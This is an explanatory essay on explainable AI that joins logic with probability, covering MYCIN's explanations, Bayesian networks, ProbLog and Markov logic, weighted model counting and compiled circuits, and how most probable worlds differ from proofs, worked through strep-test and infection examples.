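# Explaining learned decisions under uncertainty by combining logic and probability

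## What has to be explained, and what makes it uncertain

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of computer science that tries to give people reasons for a computer system's conclusions or recommendations. One line of work in the field combines logic, which derives conclusions from stated facts and rules, with probability theory, which measures how likely a statement is when the evidence is incomplete. Systems that learn from data can use both. Such a system can rarely prove its conclusion, but its designers can often have it report which rules and facts it used and how probable they make that conclusion. In *Logic meets Probability* (2017), a short review of this work, Vaishak Belle called the goal "explainable AI systems for uncertain worlds".

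### One diagnosis and several meanings of "why?"

A child comes to a clinic with a sore throat, and the doctor wants to know whether it is strep throat, an infection with group A streptococcus. In *Comparative Evaluation of Strep A Throat Swab Culture Results*, laboratory cultures detected the bacterium in 95 of 389 children with such symptoms, or 24.4%. A culture takes time, so many clinics use a rapid swab test, which is sometimes wrong. *Performance and user-friendliness of the rapid antigen detection tests* compared one such test, QuickVue, with cultures in primary care. The test was positive for 92% of infected patients and negative for 86% of uninfected patients.

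These figures come from different groups of patients, so combining them gives only an illustration. Of 1,000 such children, about 244 have the infection, and about 224 of those test positive. Of the other 756, about 106 also test positive. So about 224 of the 330 positive results, or 68%, are correct.

Suppose a program reads the positive test and recommends treatment for strep. A parent who asks "why?" may want the rule (the program takes a positive test in a child with these symptoms to mean strep), the evidence (this child's test was positive) or the degree of certainty (68%). The parent could accept the rule and the evidence and still think 68% is too low for antibiotics.

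MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, already had separate answers to these questions. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. Given what MYCIN has already recorded about the organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs, an infection from outside the hospital would be "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for one family of bacteria. The command HOW retrieves the grounds for any of those premises. For the oxygen needs, MYCIN cites another rule, again with its number. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

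William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the numbers on its causal rules generally mixed probability with a judgement about costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who read the .8 as "eight times in ten" would therefore have misread it. An ordinary probability has a fixed meaning, and one can check it against how often the event happens.

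Clancey also found that MYCIN could not explain why its rules held. One rule forbade tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but nobody had put that reason into the program, so MYCIN could display the rule but not justify it. It also could not give a medical reason for considering one hypothesis before another, because that often depended on the order in which people had entered the rules. When Clancey's group tried to teach medical students from the same rules, they were surprised at how little the explanations helped. Any method that explains a conclusion by its rules leaves the rules themselves unexplained, whether a person wrote them or a program learned them.

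### Classifiers, rules and possible worlds

A classifier is a program or formula that uses a case's features to put it into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "strep" and "not strep". Many classifiers compute a probability and compare it with a threshold. The child with the positive QuickVue test counts as a strep case if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%. The evaluation also covered a second test, DIAQUICK, which detected only 72% of infections but was negative for 98% of uninfected patients. A positive DIAQUICK result would raise the probability of strep from 24.4% to about 92%, which is above both thresholds.

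Applying a threshold to a probability discards information. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses a made-up university admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features (work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, good grades) and a threshold of 50%. An applicant with all four gets a probability of 99.7% and one who lacks only good grades gets 56.4%, so both are admitted. A first-time applicant with good grades but no work experience or entrance exam pass gets 29.3% and is rejected. The yes-or-no function produced by applying the threshold is the classifier's decision function. Explaining its output is different from explaining the probability, because a reason for admission only has to account for why the applicant's probability passes 50%.

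A logical rule has a condition and a conclusion, such as "if a patient has strep, the test is positive." In classical logic, one infected patient with a negative test refutes this rule. Probability theory can allow for such patients by using possible worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every uncertain fact. With two facts, infection and a positive test, there are four possible worlds.

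| Infected | Test positive | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.224 |
| true | false | 0.020 |
| false | true | 0.106 |
| false | false | 0.650 |

The second row, which the classical rule would delete, stays in the table with a weight of 2%. Discarding the two rows with a negative test leaves a total weight of 0.330, so the probability of infection after a positive test is 0.224/0.330, the same 68% as before.

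Each further fact doubles the number of worlds, so twenty facts make more than a million. A Bayesian network is a compact way to describe them all. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that usually run from causes to effects. Each node has a small table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) uses a standard example from 1988 about a patient who is short of breath. Smoking raises the probability of lung cancer and bronchitis, a recent visit to Asia raises that of tuberculosis, and either tuberculosis or cancer makes an abnormal X-ray likely. The network has eight yes-or-no variables, so there are 256 possible worlds, but eighteen numbers are enough to determine the probability of each.

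Reasoning in such a network can follow the arrows, from smoking to a probable X-ray result, or go against them, from shortness of breath back to its causes. It can also go from one possible cause to another. If the doctor learns that the patient has tuberculosis or cancer, both become more probable. If tuberculosis is then confirmed, cancer becomes less probable again, because tuberculosis already accounts for the finding. Statisticians call this "explaining away". People often find it strange, which is one reason a bare probability from a network makes a poor explanation.

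Derks and de Waal sort the questions a user might put to a network in much the same way as the questions about the sore throat. Some are about what the network contains. Others are about how likely one outcome is given what the doctor has seen, or which combination of diseases best accounts for the symptoms. They add questions about decisions to these older kinds: is there enough evidence to settle on a diagnosis now, and if not, what other test would help?

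### Where the uncertainty comes from

Belle names three sources of uncertainty. Measurements, such as thermometer readings, contain errors. Rules have exceptions. For example, smoking may be a factor in cancer, but it does not always lead to it. Some causes are also missing from the model, including ones its author never thought of.

Measurement errors, exceptions and missing causes affect an explanation differently. A measurement error belongs to a particular reading, so an explanation can point to the reading and the doctor can repeat the test. An exception belongs to the rule. Better readings of the same facts do not remove it, so an explanation can at most state how often the rule holds. A missing cause is worse, because the explanation cannot include it. The network in the example has no node for heart failure, so if that is why the patient is short of breath, no explanation drawn from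 the network will mention it. The network can instead raise the probability of bronchitis, tuberculosis and cancer, or leave the symptom as an exception to all of them.

In practice, the sources of uncertainty are mixed. QuickVue missed 8% of infections, and some of those misses may be due to badly taken swabs and others to something about the patient. A model that contains only the 92% detection rate cannot separate these causes.

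### Belle's case for a formal language

*Logic meets Probability* begins its argument with the advice taker, a program that John McCarthy proposed in *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), a paper from a December 1958 conference. People would state what the program needed to know as sentences in a formal language, and a general procedure would deduce what to do. In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to go to the airport. The premises include where the desk, the car and the airport are, that one can walk within the home and drive within the county, and that a thing at one place is also at any larger place containing it. From these the program should deduce that the person should walk to the car and then drive. The attraction was that anyone could improve the program's behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little knowledge of how it worked inside. At this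 stage, nobody had programmed the advice taker.

In the discussion that followed, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked one of the premises. He argued that if being "at" the desk means being next to it, the rule about places fails, because things next to each other form chains and the rule would put everything next to everything else. The objection was small, but objections of this kind persisted. In Belle's summary, critics found logic "rigid", because every sentence is either true or false, and "brittle", because every sentence in the program's store of knowledge has to hold in all possible worlds. They added that true-or-false statements are poorly suited to a thermometer's continuous errors, and that people may be unable to write down the necessary knowledge in advance.

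Bayesian networks and related models addressed much of this, since programs can learn both their numbers and their arrows from data. Belle objects that they treat the world as a flat list of variables. A medical record also contains relationships, such as symptoms that tend to occur together or run in a family, and a single logical rule can cover all patients and all their relatives. This is why researchers are interested in languages that attach probabilities to logical rules.

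Belle responds to the charge of rigidity by saying that the language of logic is indeed rigid and discrete, "but its worlds certainly need not be". In each row of the strep table, for example, the sentence "the child is infected" is either true or false, and the uncertainty lies in the weights of the rows. This seems right, but it leaves open where the weights come from. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes objected in 1969 that people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign them. Belle takes that objection seriously and reviews languages in which a probability can remain partly or wholly unspecified.

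Belle claims three benefits for formal languages. People can scrutinise what is written in them, either by verifying its properties with software or by questioning the system in conversation. They can add to existing knowledge and combine separate pieces of it. They can also describe a decision in high-level concepts instead of raw data.

The paper argues for these benefits but doesn't test them. It is a five-page review with no experiment in which people used an explanation, and no comparison with a system that lacks a formal language. The first two claims are plausible, since a person can read a written rule and add another below it. But Clancey's experience with MYCIN is a reason to doubt that readers then understand the system. Belle grants that much remains unknown about how a system's language relates to that of the person who has to decide. Belle's later position paper, *On the relevance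 of logic for AI*, restates the case and cites experiments in which neural networks given logical constraints learned from fewer examples. Those results don't show whether anyone understood the networks better.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

MYCIN's answers are built-in explanations because the program took them from its own record of the rules it had applied. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a model after training. As *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) puts it, a post-hoc explanation is "an output of the explanation method, not of the model", so it may misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

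A built-in explanation avoids that risk, but it can still be unreadable. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) note that a very large number of simple rules is as incomprehensible to a person as a complicated formula.

Some post-hoc methods use the model's internal structure. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that mattered by using gradients inside a neural network, which measure how strongly small internal changes affect the output. Other methods use only inputs and outputs. LIME, a widely used one, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to those outputs. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), methods that use a model's internals allow explanations better suited to that model, while methods that don't use them work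 on any model.

A post-hoc method can be exact. Shih and colleagues convert a finished Bayesian network classifier into a diagram of yes-or-no questions that gives the same decision for every possible input. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes post-hoc methods as approximating a model's reasoning from its record of inputs and outputs, which fits LIME but is too narrow as a definition because it excludes exact methods like this one.

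For surrogates, which do approximate, one needs to know how good the imitation is. Fidelity is how far an explanation or surrogate agrees with the model it describes, and accuracy is how far its predictions agree with the truth. An example keeps them apart:

If a classifier answers "no strep" for every child with a cough, including those who have strep, then the rule "cough, therefore no strep" matches the classifier's answer for all of these children but is wrong about the ones who have strep.

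On those children the rule has perfect fidelity, and it has copied all of the classifier's mistakes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, concludes that one has to measure fidelity and accuracy separately. Burger adds that a fidelity figure means little until one states which inputs it covers, since a surrogate can agree with the model over a wide region and disagree with it near the case in question.

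The gap also appears in real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The scores here are values of R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than always guessing the average. The linear formula scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, so anyone who wanted a readable formula for this dataset would have done better without the network. A single dataset is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

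## How logical rules carry probabilities

Like a Bayesian network, a language that combines logical rules with probability has to describe many possible worlds compactly. There are two main designs. Probabilistic logic programs put probabilities on facts and keep the rules strict. Markov logic networks put weights on the rules, so a world that breaks a rule is less probable but still possible.

### Strict rules and uncertain facts

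A logic program consists of facts and rules, and a rule can contain variables. The rule "X calls if the alarm sounds and X hears it" covers everybody, and the computer makes an instance of it for each person by replacing X with a name. Anything the facts and rules do not imply counts as false. Under this convention, called the closed-world assumption, the rules for a statement together define it. If the alarm has only two rules, one for a burglary and one for an earthquake, it sounds exactly when there is a burglary, an earthquake or both.

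ProbLog, a language that Luc De Raedt and colleagues introduced in 2007, adds probabilistic facts to such programs. Each fact is true with a stated probability, independently of the others. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) uses an example with four such facts: a burglary (0.1), an earthquake (0.2), John hearing the alarm (0.7) and Mary hearing it (0.7). These facts can be true or false in sixteen combinations, and the probability of each combination is the product of four probabilities, one for each fact. For a burglary and an earthquake with only John hearing the alarm, it is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0042. The rules then determine everything else, here that the alarm sounds and that John calls but Mary does not, so each combination fixes one possible world.

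The success probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. John calls in six of the sixteen worlds, and their probabilities add up to 0.196. Four of those six contain a burglary, and their probabilities add up to 0.07, so the probability of a burglary given John's call is 0.07/0.196, or 36%. The most probable explanation of the call is a single world, in which there is an earthquake but no burglary and both people hear the alarm. A user who saw only that world would not learn that the probability of a burglary is 36%.

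Taisuke Sato gave this way of defining probabilities a general mathematical form in 1995, which he called "distribution semantics". Poole (2013) builds worlds the same way in *Exploiting the Rule Structure for Decision Making within the Independent Choice Logic*, but allows choices to have more than two alternatives and lets a decision-maker control some of them.

### Two proofs of one infection

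Vidal (2024), in *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, uses a small program about infections with a three-way choice. Reduced to two people, it contains this:

- Person 1 and person 2 have each had a positive test, and person 1 has been in contact with person 2.
- A positive test implies covid with probability 0.9.
- Contact with someone who has covid gives a person covid with probability 0.4, flu with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.3.

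Two independent facts are enough to express the three-way choice. The first is true with probability 0.4, and if it is true, the contact transmits covid. The second is true with probability 0.5, but it leads to flu only if the contact has not transmitted covid, so the probability of flu is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

There are two ways to prove that person 1 has covid. The positive test proves it with probability 0.9. The contact proves it if person 2 has covid and passes it on, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. These probabilities add up to 1.26, which cannot be a probability. The table of worlds shows why adding them is wrong. It omits the flu, which doesn't affect this query.

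| Test rule holds for person 1 | Test rule holds for person 2 | Contact would pass on covid | Probability | Person 1 has covid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.324 | yes |
| true | true | false | 0.486 | yes |
| true | false | true | 0.036 | yes |
| true | false | false | 0.054 | yes |
| false | true | true | 0.036 | yes |
| false | true | false | 0.054 | no |
| false | false | true | 0.004 | no |
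| false | false | false | 0.006 | no |

Both proofs work in the top row, so the sum counts its 0.324 twice. Counting the contact only where the test rule fails for person 1 corrects this and gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.936.

The 0.9 is the probability that the test rule alone makes person 1 infected. The probability that person 1 is infected given everything in the program is 0.936.

The correction is easy for two proofs but becomes hard as the number of proofs grows. Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010), in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, wanted to query networks of genes and proteins, where every path between two points proves that they are connected. Even a network with a few dozen links can have around a million paths. Some languages, such as Sato's PRISM, avoid the problem by accepting only programs in which no two proofs of a query can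 hold at once, which would exclude the infection program. ProbLog can also stop searching early and report lower and upper bounds on the answer. The test alone shows that the answer is at least 0.9. If the search stops before checking whether person 2 is infected, ProbLog can assume that person 2 is infected, which gives an upper bound of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94.

### How independent facts produce dependence

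Only the probabilistic facts are assumed to be independent. The rules can make other statements depend on one another, so the assumption is less limiting than it seems for medicine, where almost everything is related to something else. Poole models an unreliable sensor this way, and the strep test can be modeled the same way. It needs three independent facts: the child is infected (0.244), the test would detect an infection (0.92), and the test would give a false alarm in a healthy child (0.14). Two strict rules make the test positive if the child is infected and the test would detect it, or if the child is healthy and the test would give a false alarm. These facts and rules reproduce the four probabilities in the strep table.

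Riguzzi and Swift (2011) state in *Well-Definedness and Efficient Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics* that programs with independent choices can represent every joint distribution that a Bayesian network over the same statements can.

The modeller still has to notice the dependence. Suppose that both tests in the infection program came from the same batch, which is sound with probability 0.9, and that positive results from an unsound batch mean nothing. The rules for both people should then share a single fact stating that the batch is sound. Each test still implies covid with probability 0.9, but person 2 is now infected only in worlds where person 1's test also implies infection. The contact therefore adds nothing, and person 1's probability of infection drops from 0.936 to 0.9. An explanation taken from the original program would present the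 contact as additional evidence and would not show that both tests depend on the same batch.

### Markov logic

Richardson and Domingos, in *Markov Logic Networks*, start with ordinary logical rules and give each a weight. The probability of a world is

P(world) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z

where w₁ is the weight of rule 1, n₁ is the number of its instances that the world satisfies, and so on for the other rules. Z is the sum of the exponential terms over all worlds, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

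Belle gives the example of a rule, with weight 1.2, that if x smokes and x and y are friends, then y smokes. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.3, a world with one more satisfied instance of this rule is 3.3 times as probable as an otherwise equal world. Suppose Anna smokes and is Bob's friend, and only Bob's smoking is uncertain. If Bob does not smoke, one instance of the rule fails, so the odds that he smokes are 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. If Bob has two friends who smoke, the odds are about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%.

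A rule can also be absolute. The definition in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) allows infinite weights, and a world that breaks a rule with infinite weight has probability zero. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, but in Markov logic with finite weights, a contradiction only means that every world breaks some rule. Richardson and Domingos needed this tolerance for contradictions when they asked four members of a computer science department for rules about the department. The combined list of 96 rules, which included "students are not professors" and "each student has at most one advisor", was inconsistent.

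The weights are difficult to interpret. A rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false, so Belle's rule holds for any two people who are not friends. This can change the probability of the condition itself. Suppose a model has a single rule, "if R then S", with weight 1.2. The probability of S given R is 77%, but the probability of R falls from 50% to 39%, because a world without R can never break the rule. A rule about the consequences of smoking can thus lower the probability that the model assigns to smoking. Richardson and Domingos found it useful to give each kind of statement its own weight, which can roughly absorb such effects. They warn that when rules share statements, as they usually do, no single weight corresponds to a single probability. A user who learns that a conclusion rests on a rule of weight 1.2 therefore knows which rule was used, but not how often it holds.

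The two designs also treat circular rules differently. Fierens and colleagues give a ProbLog program in which people start smoking because of stress or because a friend who smokes influences them. If two friends would influence each other but neither is under stress, neither smokes, because each one's smoking would depend only on the other's. In Markov logic, however, a world in which both smoke satisfies the corresponding rules. For the same reason, Markov logic cannot in general define a path through a network as a chain of links, whereas ProbLog can do so with two rules.

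### One counting problem

Both designs lead to the same calculation, weighted model counting. It starts from a logical formula and two weights for each basic statement, one for when the statement is true and one for when it is false. An assignment makes each statement true or false, and its weight is the product of the corresponding weights. The calculation adds up the weights of all assignments that satisfy the formula.

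For the infection program, the formula combines two definitions. Person 2 has covid if and only if the test rule holds for person 2. Person 1 has covid if and only if the test rule holds for person 1, or person 2 has covid and the contact would pass it on. The test rule has weight 0.9 for holding and 0.1 for failing, and the contact has weight 0.4 for passing covid on and 0.6 for not passing it on. Derived statements, such as "person 1 has covid", have weight 1 whether true or false. Person 1 has covid in five of the assignments that satisfy the formula, and the weights of these five add up to 0.936. A question with evidence requires a second sum, over the assignments where both the evidence and the statement in question are true. The weights of the assignments in which both people have covid add up to 0.846, so if person 1 has covid, person 2 has it with probability 0.846/0.936, or about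 90%.

A Bayesian network becomes a counting problem in much the same way. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes a method that gives every number in the network's tables its own true-or-false variable. The strep network has six numbers: 0.244 and 0.756 for infection, 0.92 and 0.08 for the test result of an infected child, and 0.14 and 0.86 for that of a healthy one. The formula makes the variable for 0.92 true exactly when the child is infected and the test is positive, and treats the other five similarly. A true variable has its number as its weight, and everything else has weight 1. Four assignments satisfy the formula, one for each row of the strep table. The row with an infection and a positive test has weight 0.244 × 0.92 = 0.224, which is its probability.

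For Markov logic, *Lifted Inference with Linear Order Axiom* (2022) adds a new statement for each instance of a weighted rule. The statement is true exactly when the world satisfies that instance. For Belle's rule, it has weight exp(1.2), about 3.3, when true and 1 when false. The probability of a query is its weighted count divided by Z, the weighted count for all worlds.

### Compiled circuits

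Going through the assignments one at a time takes exponential time, and few computer scientists expect anyone to find a weighted model counting method that is fast for every formula. Knowledge compilation does the hard work only once, by rewriting the formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates whose inputs are basic statements and their negations. To count, the computer replaces each input with its weight, multiplies at the "and" gates and adds at the "or" gates.

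Multiplying and adding give the right result only if the circuit has certain properties. One of them, decomposability, means that the inputs of an "and" gate have no statements in common. Every way to satisfy one input can then be combined with every way to satisfy the other, so the weights multiply. Without decomposability, the product can be wrong. In the infection program, person 1 has covid exactly when "the test rule holds for person 1 or for person 2" and "the test rule holds for person 1 or the contact would pass on covid" are both true. These conditions have probabilities 0.99 and 0.94, but multiplying them gives 0.931 instead of the correct 0.936, because both depend on person 1's test.

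Determinism means that no world makes more than one input of an "or" gate true, so adding the inputs' probabilities counts no world twice. The two proofs in the infection program can both hold in the same world, which is why their probabilities added up to 1.26. A compiler can fix this by splitting into two cases: either the test rule holds for person 1, or it fails for person 1 but holds for person 2, and the contact would pass on covid. The resulting circuit is decomposable and deterministic, and it gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.936.

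A further condition, smoothness, requires all inputs of an "or" gate to involve the same statements. The infection circuit is not smooth because one case includes no statement about person 2. The circuit still gives the correct result because the weights of each missing statement and its negation add up to 1. Markov logic weights such as 3.3 and 1 do not add up to 1, so the compiler has to insert the missing statements.

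Each gate needs only one calculation, so the time for a count grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. One circuit can also compute many different probabilities. The circuit for John's call gives a probability of 0.196. Setting the weight of "no earthquake" to zero and running the circuit again gives 0.14, so the probability of an earthquake given the call is 0.14/0.196, or 71%.

Determinism seems to make fast counting possible. Among the circuit types compared in *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011), decomposability alone was enough for a fast test of whether any world satisfies the formula, but every type that allowed fast counting was deterministic. According to *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018), a program can check decomposability in linear time, but checking determinism is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. Case splits like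 the one above need no such check, because a statement and its negation are never both true.

The difficulty is the size of the circuit. A compiler has to keep splitting a formula into cases until the remaining parts share no statements, and if everything in the formula is connected, the number of cases can double with each new statement. *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023) states that compilation time may be exponential in the number of variables. The circuit can also be exponentially large, and counting then takes exponential time even though it is linear in the circuit's size. Much depends on how the compiler arranges the variables. Darwiche notes that for one common type of circuit, the arrangement can determine whether the size is linear or exponential.

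Compiling a program into a circuit preserves its answers but not the form of its rules. A gate in a large circuit may not correspond to anything the programmer wrote, so anyone who wants reasons has to go back to the rules and proofs. Shih and colleagues converted a classifier's decisions into a diagram closely related to these circuits.

### Learning the numbers and the rules

If every example records whether each fact was true, counting is enough to learn the probabilities in a ProbLog program. The best estimate of the probability of a burglary is the share of examples with a burglary. Usually the records are incomplete. For example, they might include that John called, but not whether there was an earthquake.

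For this case Fierens and colleagues use expectation maximisation, a standard method in statistics. The method starts from random probabilities and works out how probable each unrecorded fact is in each example. It then treats these values as fractional counts, calculates new probabilities from them, and repeats until the fit to the data stops improving. With the probabilities given above, a night on which John called would count as 0.36 of a burglary and 0.71 of an earthquake. Only the weights in each example's circuit change between rounds, so the program has to compile each circuit only once.

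Fierens and colleagues applied the method to university web pages, which the program had to sort into classes such as course pages and student pages. Its rules allow a class to follow from a word on the page or from the class of a linked page. The program learns a separate probability for each pair of word and class, and a person can read these entries one by one. Three details show that reading them takes some care:

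- A learned probability of zero may only mean that no example contained relevant evidence.
- The program includes a catch-all cause for pages whose class neither words nor links account for. When a conclusion rests on that cause, the program has no informative reason to offer.
- The learned program was too large for exact calculation, so the researchers tested a version without the probabilistic facts whose learned probability was below 0.05. Anyone reading the full program would be reading something slightly different from what they tested.

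To learn the weights in Markov logic, an algorithm compares the number of instances of each rule that the data satisfy with the number expected under the current weights. If the data satisfy more, the algorithm raises the weight. Calculating the expected number exactly is too slow, so Richardson and Domingos instead used pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each statement from the actual truth values of the statements that share a rule with it. Their data about the department had 3,380 true statements out of more than four million possible ones.

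A program can learn the rules as well. Inductive logic programming methods search a database for rules that hold at least approximately. Richardson and Domingos used one such system, CLAUDIEN, to refine the volunteers' rules and find new ones. A learned rule is as easy to read as one written by a person but, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, it doesn't include the reason behind it.

### Circuits learned directly from data

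A circuit can also be learned from data, without rules. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, defines a probabilistic circuit as a network with three kinds of node. Input nodes are simple probability distributions, often over one variable. A product node multiplies distributions over separate sets of variables, which treats those sets as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same variables, which amounts to dividing the population into groups. For example, the strep table can be written as a small circuit in which a sum node with weights 0.244 and 0.756 joins two products, one for infected children, whose tests are positive with probability 0.92, and one for healthy children, whose tests are positive with probability 0.14.

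Peharz notes that a probabilistic circuit can predict a missing symptom from the others because it represents all the variables together, unlike an ordinary neural classifier trained to predict a diagnosis from symptoms. To leave out a variable, the computer sets that variable's inputs to 1 and evaluates the circuit as usual, so the answer is exact and takes linear time. Finding the most probable explanation exactly also requires determinism, according to *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (2025). Leland (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, classes several older models as probabilistic circuits, including Bayesian networks whose connections are close enough to a tree. Other distributions that a Bayesian network describes compactly need an exponentially large circuit.

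Researchers usually learn the weights by gradient descent, as in neural networks, or by expectation maximisation. They can also learn the arrangement of the nodes, as *SymCircuit* (2026) does with reinforcement learning.

The result is harder to read than a set of rules. In the strep example, the two groups have names because infection is one of the variables. If the data contained only symptoms and test results, a learned sum node might still divide the children into groups of 24% and 76%, but nothing would identify the smaller group as the infected children. Researchers can keep part of the circuit readable by starting from written constraints. In one of Darwiche's examples, constraints on four true-or-false variables allow nine of the sixteen combinations. A compiler turns the constraints into a circuit, and learning sets only the probabilities at its "or" gates. The seven forbidden combinations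 keep probability zero whatever the data contain, and a person can check the constraints without looking at the learned numbers.

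## Explaining a probable conclusion by its proofs

Researchers in probabilistic logic use "explanation" for several things, including a whole possible world, a small set of facts, and a step-by-step proof. These explanations can conflict even in the small infection program.

### The best world and the best proof

The infection program has two proofs that person 1 has covid. The test proof has probability 0.9, and the contact proof has probability 0.36. A proof here is a minimal set of probabilistic facts that implies the conclusion when combined with the rules, a sense that Kimmig and colleagues make precise. The test proof contains one probabilistic fact, and the contact proof contains two.

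The most probable explanation is a complete world, so it assigns true or false to every uncertain fact. Among the worlds in which person 1 has covid, the most probable is the one where the test rule holds for both people and the contact passes on covid, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324. The test proof uses only one of these three choices.

The earlier table of worlds has a row with a higher probability, 0.486, but that row combines two worlds because the table leaves out the flu. In one, the contact gives person 1 the flu, and in the other, it gives person 1 neither disease. Each world has probability 0.243.

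The best world therefore depends on how finely a program divides the possibilities. ProbLog translates a three-way choice into yes-or-no facts. This translation is tailored to calculating the probability of a query, according to *The most probable explanation for probabilistic logic programs with annotated disjunctions* (Shterionov, Renkens and colleagues, 2015). When the contact rule is written with two such facts, the one that decides between flu and neither disease is still true or false when the contact has passed on covid. The world with probability 0.324 therefore splits into two worlds of 0.162 each, and the best world becomes one in which the contact did not pass on covid. The probability of the conclusion is 0.936 in both versions.

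Facts with no bearing on the conclusion also affect the best world. Suppose the program also covers ten strangers, each with a positive test. The best world must then include a choice for every stranger, which lowers its probability from 0.324 to about 0.11, while the probability of the best proof stays at 0.9. Fierens and colleagues point out that one can give each irrelevant fact its more probable value. This is why Mary hears the alarm in the most probable explanation of John's call, although that has nothing to do with his call.

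The best world need not even contain the best proof, as Vidal notes. Suppose a picnic is cancelled if it rains (probability 0.4) or if both hosts are busy (probability 0.6 for each). Rain is the best proof, with probability 0.4, compared with 0.36 for both hosts being busy. But the best world is a dry day with both hosts busy, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The best rainy world also has both hosts busy, and its probability is only 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144.

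| Kind of explanation | In the infection program | Probability | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | Both tests are right and the contact passes on covid | 0.324 | Which complete world is the most probable, if person 1 has covid? |
| Best proof | Person 1's test is right | 0.9 | Which single set of facts is most likely to guarantee the conclusion? |
| All proofs together | Person 1's test is right, or person 2 is infected and passes it on | 0.936 | How probable is the conclusion? |
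| Proof tree | The steps from the tests and the contact to the infection | one for each proof | How does the conclusion follow? |

The most probable proof is usually more useful than the most probable world to someone who wants a reason for a conclusion. *MAP Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2020) describes such a proof as a partial world, which leaves some facts open because the conclusion holds whether they are true or false. The proof is also relatively easy to find. ProbLog extends proofs step by step and drops a partial proof once its probability falls below that of the best complete proof so far.

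A best world is more useful when the question concerns the whole situation, such as which combination of faults a machine has. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) also lists a task between the two. The user picks a few statements, and the computer finds their most probable combination given the evidence, summing the probabilities over everything else. If person 1 has covid and the user asks only about person 2, the answer is that person 2 has it too, with probability 90%.

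### From a query to a proof tree

Vidal's 2024 method shows how the conclusion follows, which none of these probabilities does. It uses resolution, a standard procedure that works backwards from a query. Resolution replaces a statement with the conditions of a rule that implies it, and repeats this until only given facts remain. In Vidal's version, the program also records which alternative it used, and for whom, whenever a rule involves chance.

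In the infection program, resolution can replace "person 1 has covid" with "person 1 had a positive test", which is a given fact. This branch records that the test rule holds for person 1. Another branch replaces the query with "person 1 had contact with person 2, and person 2 has covid", and records that the contact passes on covid. Proving that person 2 has covid then adds to the record that the test rule holds for person 2. A branch fails if its record contradicts itself, for example if the same contact would have to cause both covid and flu.

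Conditions with "not" are harder, because a negative statement is true only where every proof of the positive one fails. Vidal illustrates this with a larger program:

- Contact with an infected person passes on covid or flu only if the other person is not protected.
- Everyone wears an FFP2 mask, a tight-fitting filter mask (0.3), a surgical mask (0.4), a cloth mask (0.1) or no mask (0.2).
- Everyone is vaccinated with probability 0.8.
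- Everyone is young (0.2), adult (0.5) or neither (0.3), and people who are not young are vulnerable with probability 0.6.
- An FFP2 mask protects its wearer, and vaccination protects anyone who is not vulnerable.

To handle "not vulnerable", the program first finds every proof of "vulnerable". There are two, one for adults and one for people who are neither young nor adult, and both use the vulnerability rule. It then searches for the smallest sets of choices that contradict both proofs. One set contains only the choice that the vulnerability rule fails, and another contains only the choice that the person is young. Choosing "adult" would contradict one proof and choosing "neither" would contradict the other, but nobody can be both, so the program discards that combination.

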